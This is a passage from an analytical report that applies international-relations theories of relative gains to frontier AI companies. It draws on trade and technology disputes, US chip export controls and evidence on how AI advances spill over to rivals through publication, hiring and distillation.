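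Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes the result on different grounds. He argues that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now usually form when an existing one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. On these assumptions, concerns about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases. Suppose a company of size 100 splits into two of size 50. Know-how worth 10 would have made the original company 10 percent stronger, but it makes either successor 20 percent stronger. Some AI companies also form when people leave existing ones, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and engineers commonly describe progress in ratios, such as halving the computing power needed for a given result. Mosher's assumptions may therefore fit the AI industry better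 than Snidal's do.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, reached a conclusion close to Snidal's by a different route. He argued that when there are several major powers and alliances shift easily, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting back on trade, and that states must also consider how much economic conflict worsens the threats they face. A laboratory faces a comparable choice when a rival wants to buy access to its model. If three other companies sell something similar, refusing the sale hardly weakens the rival. The refusal may also persuade the rival to build its own model and make it less willing to discuss common safety rules.

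### A deal with one rival, or publication to all

Snidal's result concerns deals that benefit only the parties who make them. An AI laboratory can often also give an advance to everyone. The following derivation, which is original to this report, compares the two options.

Take a field of five companies, the laboratory and four rivals, that start level. As in the first section, the laboratory's own gain from an advance is 1, k is 2, and any rival that gets the advance gains s = 1.2. The laboratory compares itself with the average rival. If it gives the advance to one company under a confidential agreement, the average rival gains 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.3, and the advance is worth

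1 + 2(1 − 0.3) = 2.4.

If it publishes, every rival gains 1.2, so the average is also 1.2 and the advance is worth

1 + 2(1 − 1.2) = 0.6.

That value assumes a single rival. Additional rivals reduce the loss from a private deal, but not the loss from publication. With a shared hazard of h = 1, the deal has a net value of +1.4 and publication −0.4. Holding h fixed favors publication, since h would probably change. If each rival that received the method added 0.3 to the hazard, the deal would add 0.3 by reaching one rival, and publication would add 1.2 by reaching four.

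The deal keeps its advantage only while the partner keeps the method secret. Let p be the chance that the method leaks to the other three companies. The expected value of the deal is then 2.4 − 1.8p, and at h = 1 the deal stops being worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.78. A laboratory that expects its partner's employees to move freely between companies should treat the deal as close to publication.

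Little has been published on the question. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one researcher found in a master's dissertation that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods among several actors when states care about both relative and absolute gains. A public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that is not depleted by use. The researcher's later project was to cover goods from which members can exclude outsiders, goods that members must divide, and cases where cooperators can leave for another group.

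An example shows how the result could reverse. Suppose companies A and B each spend 3 to develop a tool worth 4 to every company that has it, so each gains 1. If they are the only two companies, the project is worth 1 to A, since their gains are equal. Now add three companies that use the tool without paying for it and so gain 4 each. A's average rival then gains 3.25, and with k = 2 the project is worth 1 + 2(1 − 3.25) = −3.5 to A. Adding competitors has made the concern for relative gains a greater obstacle. If A and B could keep the tool to themselves, the three outsiders would gain nothing, and the project would be worth 2.5 to A. This is a reason to share a costly advance within a group that outsiders cannot join for free, unless it is a protective tool that the laboratory wants everyone to have.

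All of this assumes that the right comparison is with the average rival, which may be wrong. A company that wants a decent share of a market can reasonably look at the average, but one that fears someone else will be first to build a system that decides the contest has to look at the leading rival. If the five companies start level and the laboratory gives its method to one of them, that company becomes the strongest rival with a gain of 1.2. The deal is then worth 0.6, the same as publication, because the gain is no longer averaged across all five. When the comparison is with the leading rival, helping a company far behind the others is much safer than helping one near the front.

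### Why a state might care about relative gains

Powell's model leaves out k, which so far has been a preference that each competitor starts with. The states in his model want only to maximize their own absolute gains, and they care about relative gains only when a rival could use an advantage to harm them.

The model lets states interact over time and adds the option of using force. Without that option, repetition makes cooperation possible because players can retaliate against defection in later rounds. Miller's *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 under mutual cooperation and 15 under mutual defection. But Miller points out that a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. An eliminated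 player can't retaliate, so the threat that sustained cooperation is gone.

In Powell's game, a state that gains more in the first period has better prospects in a fight. Whether that matters depends on how much states would lose by fighting. If they would lose enough, nobody will attack, a relative loss does no further harm, and the states can cooperate much as institutionalists expect. If they would lose little, a state can use its relative advantage to make an absolute gain later while inflicting a loss on its partner, and cooperation that would otherwise have been possible breaks down. Many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases of this model.

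In a simplified version, again with this reference's own numbers, the trade agreement is now a single payment of $10 billion to A and $15 billion to B. Afterward the two states will share $200 billion equally unless one attacks. A war would cost each side c billion dollars, and the winner would take the whole $200 billion. Without the agreement, the states are evenly matched, so each would expect 100 − c billion dollars from a war. That is less than the $100 billion it gets in peace, so neither attacks. With the agreement, B spends its extra $5 billion on its army and has a 60 percent chance of winning. B would then expect 120 − c billion dollars from a war, so it attacks if c is below 20.

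- If c is 25, B stays at peace. A ends up with 110 if it signs and 100 if it does not, so it signs.
- If c is 5, B attacks. A can expect 10 from trade and 80 − 5 = 75 from the war, 85 in all, so it refuses to sign.

A cares only about money in both cases, but fitting Grieco's function to its choices would give a k of 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. A can lose from the agreement even if no war takes place. When c is 5, B expects 115 from fighting and could demand that much in exchange for not fighting. A would then have 85 plus its 10 from trade, and this total of 95 is less than the 100 it would have had without the agreement.

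Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, allowed that Grieco's function might serve as a reduced form, a short formula for behavior that a fuller model explains. But Grieco seemed to hold that any state's utility function must include a separate term for relative gains, and Powell denied that this is true of all models. If k summarizes a situation, a laboratory should recalculate it when the situation changes, for example when a rival accepts outside inspection or when new laws limit what a company may do with a powerful system.

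In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it omitted other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Dependence could be one, since a state may fear a partner that has grown strong enough to cut off supplies, even if the partner has no intention of going to war. Widening what counts as harm can answer this sort of objection without abandoning Powell's method, because the harm still has to come from something the stronger side can do.

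Selection may also lead players to count a rival's gain as a loss. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) considers small sets of players, such as countries in a confined area, that can accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. Players with the preferences that survive evolution reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than ordinary self-interested players would. As in Snidal's arithmetic, harming a neighbor noticeably improves a player's own standing in a small group but hardly does in a large one. Frontier AI companies are a small group, and if investors and recruits favor whichever company is ahead, the companies that survive may be those that act as though k were high. That would help explain their behavior, but it would give a safety-minded laboratory a reason to share the preference only if falling behind would also prevent it from doing its safety work.

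### What companies could use instead of force

Powell's argument applies to AI companies only if a company that pulls ahead can use its advantage against its rivals without force. The main possibilities are taking their customers, hiring away their staff, shaping regulation and controlling a decisive system. These differ in how much a trailing company can lose and whether it gets another chance to compete.

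Competition for customers is the mildest kind. A rival with a better model can win business and spend the revenue on computing power, but customers can come back when the laboratory improves its own model, and a growing market may let both companies sell more. The supply of talent is more fixed in the short run, since few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals can easily make them offers. A laboratory that loses its best researchers also loses the knowledge they carry. But researchers can also move the other way, as Amodei assumes in his "race to the top" argument.

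Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes it cheap to carry out any task that people can measure, the human capacity to check the results becomes the scarce resource. They expect a company's competitive advantage to move to the talent and data that can reliably steer AI systems and certify their work. If they are right, a rival that copies a method also needs people who can tell good output from output that merely looks good. The rival may therefore gain less than the method's power suggests, which would lower s.

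But Catalini and colleagues also warn in the same paper that deploying unverified systems will become privately rational, because the company keeps the profit while society bears much of the risk. A less careful rival may skip verification, in which case scarce verification slows the careful laboratory more than its rival. Some of what looked like a limit on s would then be an increase in h.

A rival that gains influence over regulation can do more lasting harm than one that only takes customers. A company with more money, or one that a government has come to depend on, may be able to influence rules that bind all its competitors. A weak safety law may last a decade, while a laboratory can try to win back lost customers the next year. But governments listen to more than one company, so a laboratory in second place may still get a hearing.

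Control of a decisive AI system comes closest to conquest. If one company, or the state behind it, built AI that could disable its competitors' systems or dominate the economy before anyone could respond, the others would have no later round in which to recover, and the threat of retaliation would mean little. Powell's argument would then apply fully, and even a laboratory that cared only about its own aims would have to watch its rival's gains closely. The right size of k depends on how likely such an outcome is and how much the particular advance changes each competitor's chance of achieving it. People who doubt that any lead could be decisive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, should therefore use a smaller k.

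Courts and competition law restrain some of these moves between companies in the same country. A laboratory can therefore have good reason to use a lower k for a domestic competitor than for one in a hostile country, even if it thinks they are equally careless.

### Gains that grow, and gains that a rival can offset

A laboratory may decide whether to release a method years before a decisive system exists. Early gains matter to the later contest only if they last. In *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996), John Matthews argued that states have reason to worry about relative gains when gains cumulate, meaning that an advantage in one round makes a further advantage in the next more likely. If each round starts afresh, a state that did badly in one bargain can make up for it in another.

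Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, thought the realists had overlooked an obvious response, which is that a state that fears its partner's gains can arm. It is still better off trading as long as it doesn't have to spend its whole gain from trade on the military. If A gains $10 billion and B gains $15 billion, and B spends 10 percent of its gain on its army, A can match that $1.5 billion and keep $8.5 billion. At that rate, matching B would use up A's entire gain only if B gained $100 billion, ten times as much as A. Morrow concluded that concern with relative gains should not block trade even between rivals, unless states spend a large fraction of their gains on arms or divide the gains very unequally.

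By his reasoning, if the rival turns a share m of its gain against the actor, and the actor can offset each unit of that share with one unit of its own gain, the actor comes out ahead as long as s is below 1/m. With m at 10 percent, the limit is 10. This is far more permissive than the first section's test, where s could be no higher than 1.5 with a k of 2 and no hazard.

AI that speeds up its own development weakens Morrow's argument in two ways. First, a better AI system can help build the next one, whereas an army does not grow the economy that pays for it. A rival may therefore put nearly all of its gain into further capability, which pushes both m and the limit on s toward 1. Second, a laboratory may have only weeks to respond to a competitor whose systems are already designing their successors, while a state can respond over several years as its neighbor raises new divisions.

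Matthews's condition seems to fit this case better, though that depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path of progress, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the laggard always has half the leader's capability. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every two months, the same six-month delay leaves the laggard with an eighth. The gap therefore cumulates if power depends on relative capability, but not if the leader cares mainly about how many months it has for safety work before the laggard catches up.

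The same acceleration makes each piece of help more valuable to the rival. A method that saves the rival two months raises its capability by about a quarter in the slower case and doubles it in the faster one. So an advance that was harmless to share when progress was slow could be dangerous to share later, even if it saved the rival no more time.

Acceleration has limits, however, because new chips, power stations and long experiments take time no matter how good the software is. Trailing and leading companies alike can buy the first two. While these inputs limit the speed of progress, a laboratory can offset much of a rival's gain by spending more, as Morrow's states do. If software alone could drive progress for a long stretch, a laboratory would find it much harder to catch up by spending more.

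Offsetting also has a drawback missing from Morrow's argument. Suppose that s is 1.5 and the rival uses 40 percent of its gain against the laboratory. Matching that takes 0.6 and leaves the laboratory with 0.4 of its original gain. If the laboratory matches the rival by training more powerful models sooner, and this raises the shared hazard by 0.5, the advance becomes a net loss. The laboratory could instead use the 0.6 to protect its systems from theft and help others defend themselves against misuse, which would counter some of the threat without speeding up the race.

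## How states have acted when trade or technology strengthened a rival

Powell's argument implies that a government should accept a partner's larger gain when it does not expect the partner to use that gain against it, and Snidal's implies that it should also worry less about such gains when it has many competitors. Political scientists have compared such predictions with trade negotiations, decades of trade statistics and public opinion surveys. Motives are the hardest to establish, because a government that restricts trade to protect jobs may say it is protecting national security.

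### Bargains between allies

Grieco tested his argument in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), which examines how the United States and the European Community carried out the Tokyo Round codes in the 1980s. The codes came out of world trade negotiations that ended in 1979, and they dealt with obstacles other than tariffs, such as product standards and governments' habit of buying from domestic firms. Institutionalists would expect the two sides to cooperate, because they were allies, dealt with each other constantly and could watch each other's conduct. The codes on customs valuation, import licensing and antidumping worked fairly well, but those on government procurement, technical standards and subsidies ran into trouble. Grieco traced much of the trouble over procurement and standards to European fears that American firms would gain more.

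This fits his expectation that k is above zero even between allies, but domestic politics could explain it too. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a 1992 review that covered Grieco's book, Milner observed that research on cooperation had focused on the international system and relied on game theory. That approach leaves out groups inside each country. For instance, Europe's state telephone companies bought much of their equipment from national suppliers, which had reason to lobby against American competition regardless of which economy gained more.

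By the late 1980s, the Soviet threat was receding and Japan was challenging American firms in several advanced industries. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno studied how the US government debated its response in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He found that officials worried about Japan's relative gains in all three, but that the worry affected policy to different degrees.

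Of these cases, the aircraft dispute most resembles the problem an AI laboratory faces. Japan wanted to replace its aging F-1 fighters and agreed in 1988 to develop a new plane, the FSX, from the American F-16. Critics in Washington objected that Japan would use what it learned to build up a civil aircraft industry. In 1989 the Bush administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40 percent of the production work for American firms and restricted Japan's access to the F-16's flight-control software. The United States thus kept the agreement but tried to lower s in the first section's test. Japanese engineers then wrote their own flight-control software, so the restriction delayed them but also gave them a reason to learn.

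The United States sought a larger share of the gains from satellites. It threatened sanctions under a 1988 trade law because Japan's government favored domestic satellite makers. According to Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999), the two governments settled in June 1990 and the United States imposed no sanctions. The terms were not legally binding, but Japan substantially followed them.

In television, concern for relative gains had little effect on policy. American electronics companies asked for more than $1 billion in government support to catch up with Japan, and the administration refused. Mastanduno argues that officials were willing to force open a foreign market but believed that the government should not run an industrial policy at home. Within a few years, engineers in the United States had developed digital systems that made Japan's analog one obsolete. The forecast that Japan's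 lead would last was wrong, so a high estimate of k based on it would have been wrong too.

### Trade with allies and with likely enemies

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, looked in trade statistics for signs that states worry about relative gains. They reasoned that trade makes a country's economy more efficient, which frees resources for its army. Trade therefore strengthens a country's own side if the partner is an ally, and the other side if the partner is an adversary. This effect on security is a side effect of trade, which economists call an externality.

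Gowa and Mansfield studied trade between major powers over an 80-year period beginning in 1905, controlling for factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. They found that allies traded substantially more with each other than other pairs did. The effect was stronger when two superpowers dominated the world than when there were several major powers, as Snidal's argument implies. Gowa and Mansfield expected this for a different reason, which is that an ally is less likely to change sides when there are only two camps. The years with two superpowers are also the years after 1945, when the United States was promoting open trade among its allies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of powers from the effect of American policy.

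In *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, Long (2003) noted that past studies disagreed about how alliances affect trade. He thought they had mixed together different kinds of alliance, since some allies promise to fight for each other and others promise only to consult or stay neutral. Among major powers, he found more trade between states that had promised to fight for each other than between other allies, who traded no more than states with no alliance. A weaker promise seems to do little to make a partner's gains less threatening. Two laboratories that belong to the same safety forum but have accepted no inspections might be in a similar position.

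Liberman argued that earlier studies had exaggerated how much states seek relative gains because they failed to separate policies meant for security from policies meant for prosperity. The two are hard to separate in the satellite dispute, since American officials may have feared Japan's growing technological power, but American satellite makers also wanted the orders.

Liberman therefore turned to states that had a likely enemy and traded with it anyway. Before the First World War, German industry overtook Britain's in steel, and British politicians campaigned for tariffs to stop Germany from gaining at Britain's expense, but Britain kept its markets open. Before the Second World War, the United States kept selling oil and scrap metal to Japan while Japan was fighting in China. Liberman took both cases as support for his view that a rival's relative gains matter little when there are several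 major powers. He also expected that the countries most threatening to each other would usually gain little relative to each other by trading.

Liberman's distinction between motives also applies to his own cases. British voters rejected tariffs in 1906 partly because they wanted cheap food, so the vote is weak evidence of how much they feared Germany. In the American case, the United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan in 1940, then cut off oil in the summer of 1941, after supplying about four-fifths of Japan's oil imports. Japan's advance into Indochina, not its economic growth, triggered the embargo, so the embargo does not refute Liberman. But the United States, after tolerating Japan's enrichment for years, was still willing to cut off a product that Japan's forces needed. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, which illustrates Liberman's warning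 that economic conflict can make a threat worse.

Some states keep trading with each other while at war. In *Sleeping with the Enemy*, Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy (1999) examined seven pairs of states over the period since 1870. In most cases, war did not significantly change the previous path of trade between the two states, although trade sometimes fell temporarily. Charles Anderton and John Carter (2001) applied the same method to 27 pairs and found more disruption, especially between major powers. Seven pairs are too few to settle the matter, but trade between enemies is hard to reconcile with a simple rule against strengthening a rival.

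In *Trade in War*, Mariya Grinberg explains why states trade with their enemies during a war. For each product, she considers how quickly the enemy can turn it into military power, which she calls conversion time, and how much revenue the state would lose by stopping the trade. A state can safely sell goods that the enemy cannot use in the current war. If stopping would do lasting damage to its revenue, it has a reason to keep selling even goods that the enemy can use soon, because it needs the money for its long-term security. These considerations favor a ban only when conversion time is short and the loss of revenue is small. Grinberg adds that a state also has to consider how much business it would lose to neutral countries.

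### What people say they would accept

Governments answer to the public, and experiments can isolate what people object to, which trade statistics cannot do. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that people's attention to relative gains depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many followed a different rule, such as dividing the benefits fairly.

*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, by Yeung and Quek, describes another experiment, run by Rousseau. He asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. Each person read about one partner. They were more likely to support the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Military threat alone can't explain this, since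 Japan was an American ally and Russia was not. Concern about economic competitors may also have influenced the answers.

Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro asked Americans about twelve versions of a hypothetical trade agreement, varying the partner's wealth and the threat it posed. Respondents most favored restricting trade when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy.

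In *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) varied the jobs that a trade policy would create or destroy in the United States and its trading partner. Across their national sample, people supported a policy that created American jobs about equally whether the partner gained or lost jobs. But people who saw trade as a contest for jobs, or who approved of some groups dominating others, were less willing to support a policy that helped both countries and found a policy more attractive when the partner lost jobs.

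Yeung and Quek suspected that the average hid two opposing reactions, a wish to come out ahead and a reluctance to hurt anyone. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned respondents to eight groups, and each group rated a policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor).

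Four groups considered removing limits on imports, which would benefit both countries. Support fell when people were told that the foreign citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. The other four groups considered imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and harm foreigners. Support also fell when these people were told that foreigners would lose significantly more than Americans gained, although this should have raised support among anyone who cared only about relative position.

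| Policy and added information | Partner | Change in support | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, and the partner gains more | China | −0.71 | 435 |
| Both gain, and the partner gains more | Unnamed country | −0.29 | 415 |
| The partner loses more than Americans gain | China | −0.57 | 438 |
| The partner loses more than Americans gain | Unnamed country | −0.80 | 445 |

The −0.29 figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Naming China appears to make relative gains matter more, but chance could account for the difference between −0.71 and −0.29, which has a standard error of about 0.26 by a rough calculation from the published results.

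When respondents read that Chinese citizens would lose more than Americans gained, the share who explained their answers by concern for other people rose by 16 percentage points, while the share who feared retaliation did not rise. Some may simply have disliked a policy that left the world worse off overall, which Yeung and Quek find hard to rule out. The questions also concerned the welfare of Chinese citizens, and people might be much less generous about a technology that would strengthen China's army.

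An advance that helps both a laboratory and its rival resembles the first policy, where people did object to the other side gaining more. Many people would probably see a difference between declining to share a new method and cutting a rival off from something it already depends on, even if both widened the gap equally.

### American controls on advanced chips

The American firm Nvidia earns revenue from each advanced AI chip it sells to a Chinese company, but the sale also gives that company more computing power. US administrations have changed policy several times on whether to allow these sales.

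In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously held that it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He argued that this was no longer enough because so much other technology depends on advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The two policies treat relative gains differently. Grieco's function gives every unit of the gap the same weight, which fits Sullivan's new policy, under which any increase in the lead is worth having. Under the sliding scale, a lead of two generations was enough, and extending it further did not justify losing a sale.

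A limit that rises with the best chips and a limit fixed at one speed also have different effects over time. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. A buyer that is always allowed chips two generations old will always have chips a quarter as fast as the best. If the government instead fixes the limit at the speed that buyer is allowed today, then after two more generations the buyer's chips will be only a sixteenth as fast as the best, unless it learns to make better ones itself.

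In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to sell it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration agreed to allow sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that China would be getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the considerably faster H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. That decision was much closer to the sliding scale than to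 Sullivan's policy.

Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers in other countries. A newer rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, tightens control again by requiring licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The government is thus trying to control who uses a chip as well as where it is. The next section covers how far access to chips limits what Chinese developers can build.

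The original chip controls are the best evidence among these cases that a state will give up money to hold back a rival. Liberman thought earlier studies had failed to rule out the protection of domestic industry as a motive. That motive cannot explain these controls, because they hurt the American company most affected, which opposed them. The later sales are harder to interpret, since a government that takes a share of the revenue has a financial motive.

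Grinberg's two questions help explain why Americans disagree about the controls. Supporters think China can turn chips into military and economic power within a few years at most, and that Nvidia can find other customers. Opponents think the lost revenue would have paid for American research, and that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, a Chinese chip designer. The controls can work only because there are few alternatives. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan placed their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment. But as with the FSX software, a buyer that cannot get a product has more reason to learn to make it.

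### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The table sets the main cases side by side. The entries on military use and on other sources of supply are rough judgments.

| Case | Relationship | Military use | Other sources for the rival | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSX fighter, 1989 | Allies | Direct | Few | Sold, with limits on shared technology |
| Satellites, 1989–90 | Allies | Some | Japan could build its own | Demanded access to Japan's market |
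| High-definition television, around 1990 | Allies | Some | Japan was ahead | Refused large subsidies |
| British trade with Germany before 1914 | Likely enemies | Mostly indirect | Many | Kept trading |
| American oil for Japan | Likely enemies | Direct | Few | Sold until 1941, then cut off |
| AI chips for China since 2022 | Adversaries | Direct and indirect | Few | Restricted, with partial reversals |

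In the fighter, oil and chip cases, states withheld something from a rival. Each product had a direct military use, and the rival had few other places to get it. Because both conditions were present in all three cases, the cases cannot show which matters more. Researchers also tend to choose disputes that attracted attention at the time, so they may miss the many times a government let a rival gain more and nobody objected.

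The evidence conflicts most on how much it matters who the rival is. Gowa and Mansfield found that major powers traded more with allies. In Yeung and Quek's survey, when both countries gained, support fell if respondents learned that the partner would gain more. It fell further if the partner was China, though chance could explain that difference. Yet the United States bargained hard with Japan, an ally, over technology, while Britain left its markets open to the country it would soon fight. One possible explanation is that governments react to commercial competition as well as to danger, and allies with advanced economies often compete in the same industries. A laboratory that behaved the same way would guard its advances most closely from its closest market competitor, even if a more distant one was much less careful.

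### From states to laboratories

Many of these studies depend on the possibility of war. Gowa and Mansfield's reasoning concerns armies, as does Grinberg's, so neither applies directly to two companies in the same country. The disputes between the United States and Japan are a better guide for companies, because neither country expected to fight the other and they argued largely about whose industry would lead. In those disputes, the United States mostly bargained over its share and rarely withdrew.

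Companies also answer to governments. If a regulator requires every developer to test its models before release, a rival that copies a method has to meet the same requirement, which makes its gain less dangerous. No authority could have assured Britain in 1910 that Germany would be held to such a rule. On the other hand, companies that agree to refuse a competitor's business could be breaking competition law, whereas the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were free to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment at about the same time.

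A company that owns part of a rival shares in the rival's gains. Google has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it through the Gemini models. In the first section's example where the rival gains more, with k = 2 and s = 1.2, the advance is worth 0.6 before counting any hazard. If the company owned a tenth of its rival and received a tenth of the rival's gain, the stake would add 0.12. It would need to own a third of the rival to cancel the relative loss. Small stakes therefore reduce the rivalry without removing it, and only where the rival's gains are financial. They do not protect a laboratory from a competitor's carelessness.

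Engineers move between AI companies far more freely than between rival states' military programs, and a chipmaker has a strong incentive to sell to all of those companies. These ties make it harder to withhold an advance from a domestic rival than from a foreign one.

Grinberg's reasoning about products may apply to laboratories better than the findings about alliances do. A laboratory that keeps a training method secret usually loses little revenue, and a rival could put the method to use within months or even weeks. She would expect a state to stop trading under those conditions. But selling access to a finished model pays for the laboratory's research, so refusing customers is expensive. Anthropic sells its Claude models through the cloud services of Google and Amazon, both of which develop competing models, but it refuses to sell to companies based in China. That resembles the way states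 treat allies and adversaries. However, any customer that can train its own model on Claude's answers could also benefit quickly, wherever it is based.

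## How much of an AI advance reaches rivals, and how soon

Rivals can benefit from Anthropic's work by training a model on Claude's answers, but they can also read about a method, work it out once they know it is possible, hire someone who helped develop it, or buy the finished model and use it to speed up their own research. A successful release can also persuade them to spend more, even if they learn nothing technical from it. The spillover s covers all of these, and a laboratory that wants to lower it has to deal with each one differently.

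### Publication and proof that something works

Rivals gain the most, with the least effort, from what a company publishes. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which lets anyone run the model or train it further. Frontier companies benefit from openness too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models.

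Frontier companies now keep many of their training methods secret. As a result, they miss outside criticism and perhaps lose some recruits who want to publish, and academic safety researchers lose access to the methods. A company can compromise by publishing late. If it waits until rivals have worked out the method, publishing helps them little, but outside researchers also have to wait until then.

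Secrecy cannot hide that a method worked. A company with ten plausible ideas and enough computing power to test two gains a lot from learning which one worked elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organization that measures AI progress, compares this to the first four-minute mile, after which other runners realized they could do it too. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers. Several laboratories released similar models within months, some trained with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

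A laboratory could prevent this only by withholding the model itself, which would mean giving up the revenue and influence that a release brings. Even after a release, copying takes time. Epoch AI points out that a rival who knew at once how to reproduce a model would still need a training run of perhaps three months. Most rivals also have to find out what works. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

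### Staff who move

Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that outsiders have trouble reconstructing, such as which experiments failed. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI, but many others leave universities for the largest laboratories. The leading laboratories also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A rich laboratory may therefore gain as much knowledge from hiring as it loses from departures.

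A laboratory can pay employees more to stay, but California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. A laboratory can also tell each team only what it needs to know. This slows research, because colleagues can't catch one another's mistakes, and it may keep safety staff from understanding the systems they assess. The law offers more help against theft, although prosecution cannot take back what a rival has already learned. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

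### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

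In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They also say the companies used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

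*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cites published counts in which Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, so a rival can begin collecting answers almost immediately. SCSP notes that these figures are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

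Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Analysts in Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also thought it was not the only explanation. Part of the agencies' evidence is hard to interpret. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the original R1 came out that January, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

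Experiments with R1 give some idea of what distillation can do. DeepSeek used it to train smaller models, and the results depended on their size and on the subject:

| Model | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill in mathematics but much less of its skill in science. From these results and a few others, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If the guess is right, distillation helps Chinese developers a great deal, but they still have to close much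 of the gap through their own work. Epoch acknowledges that the evidence for its guess is thin.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but these contract terms do little against a customer who hides behind an intermediary. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. With altered answers, an honest customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers without knowing it.

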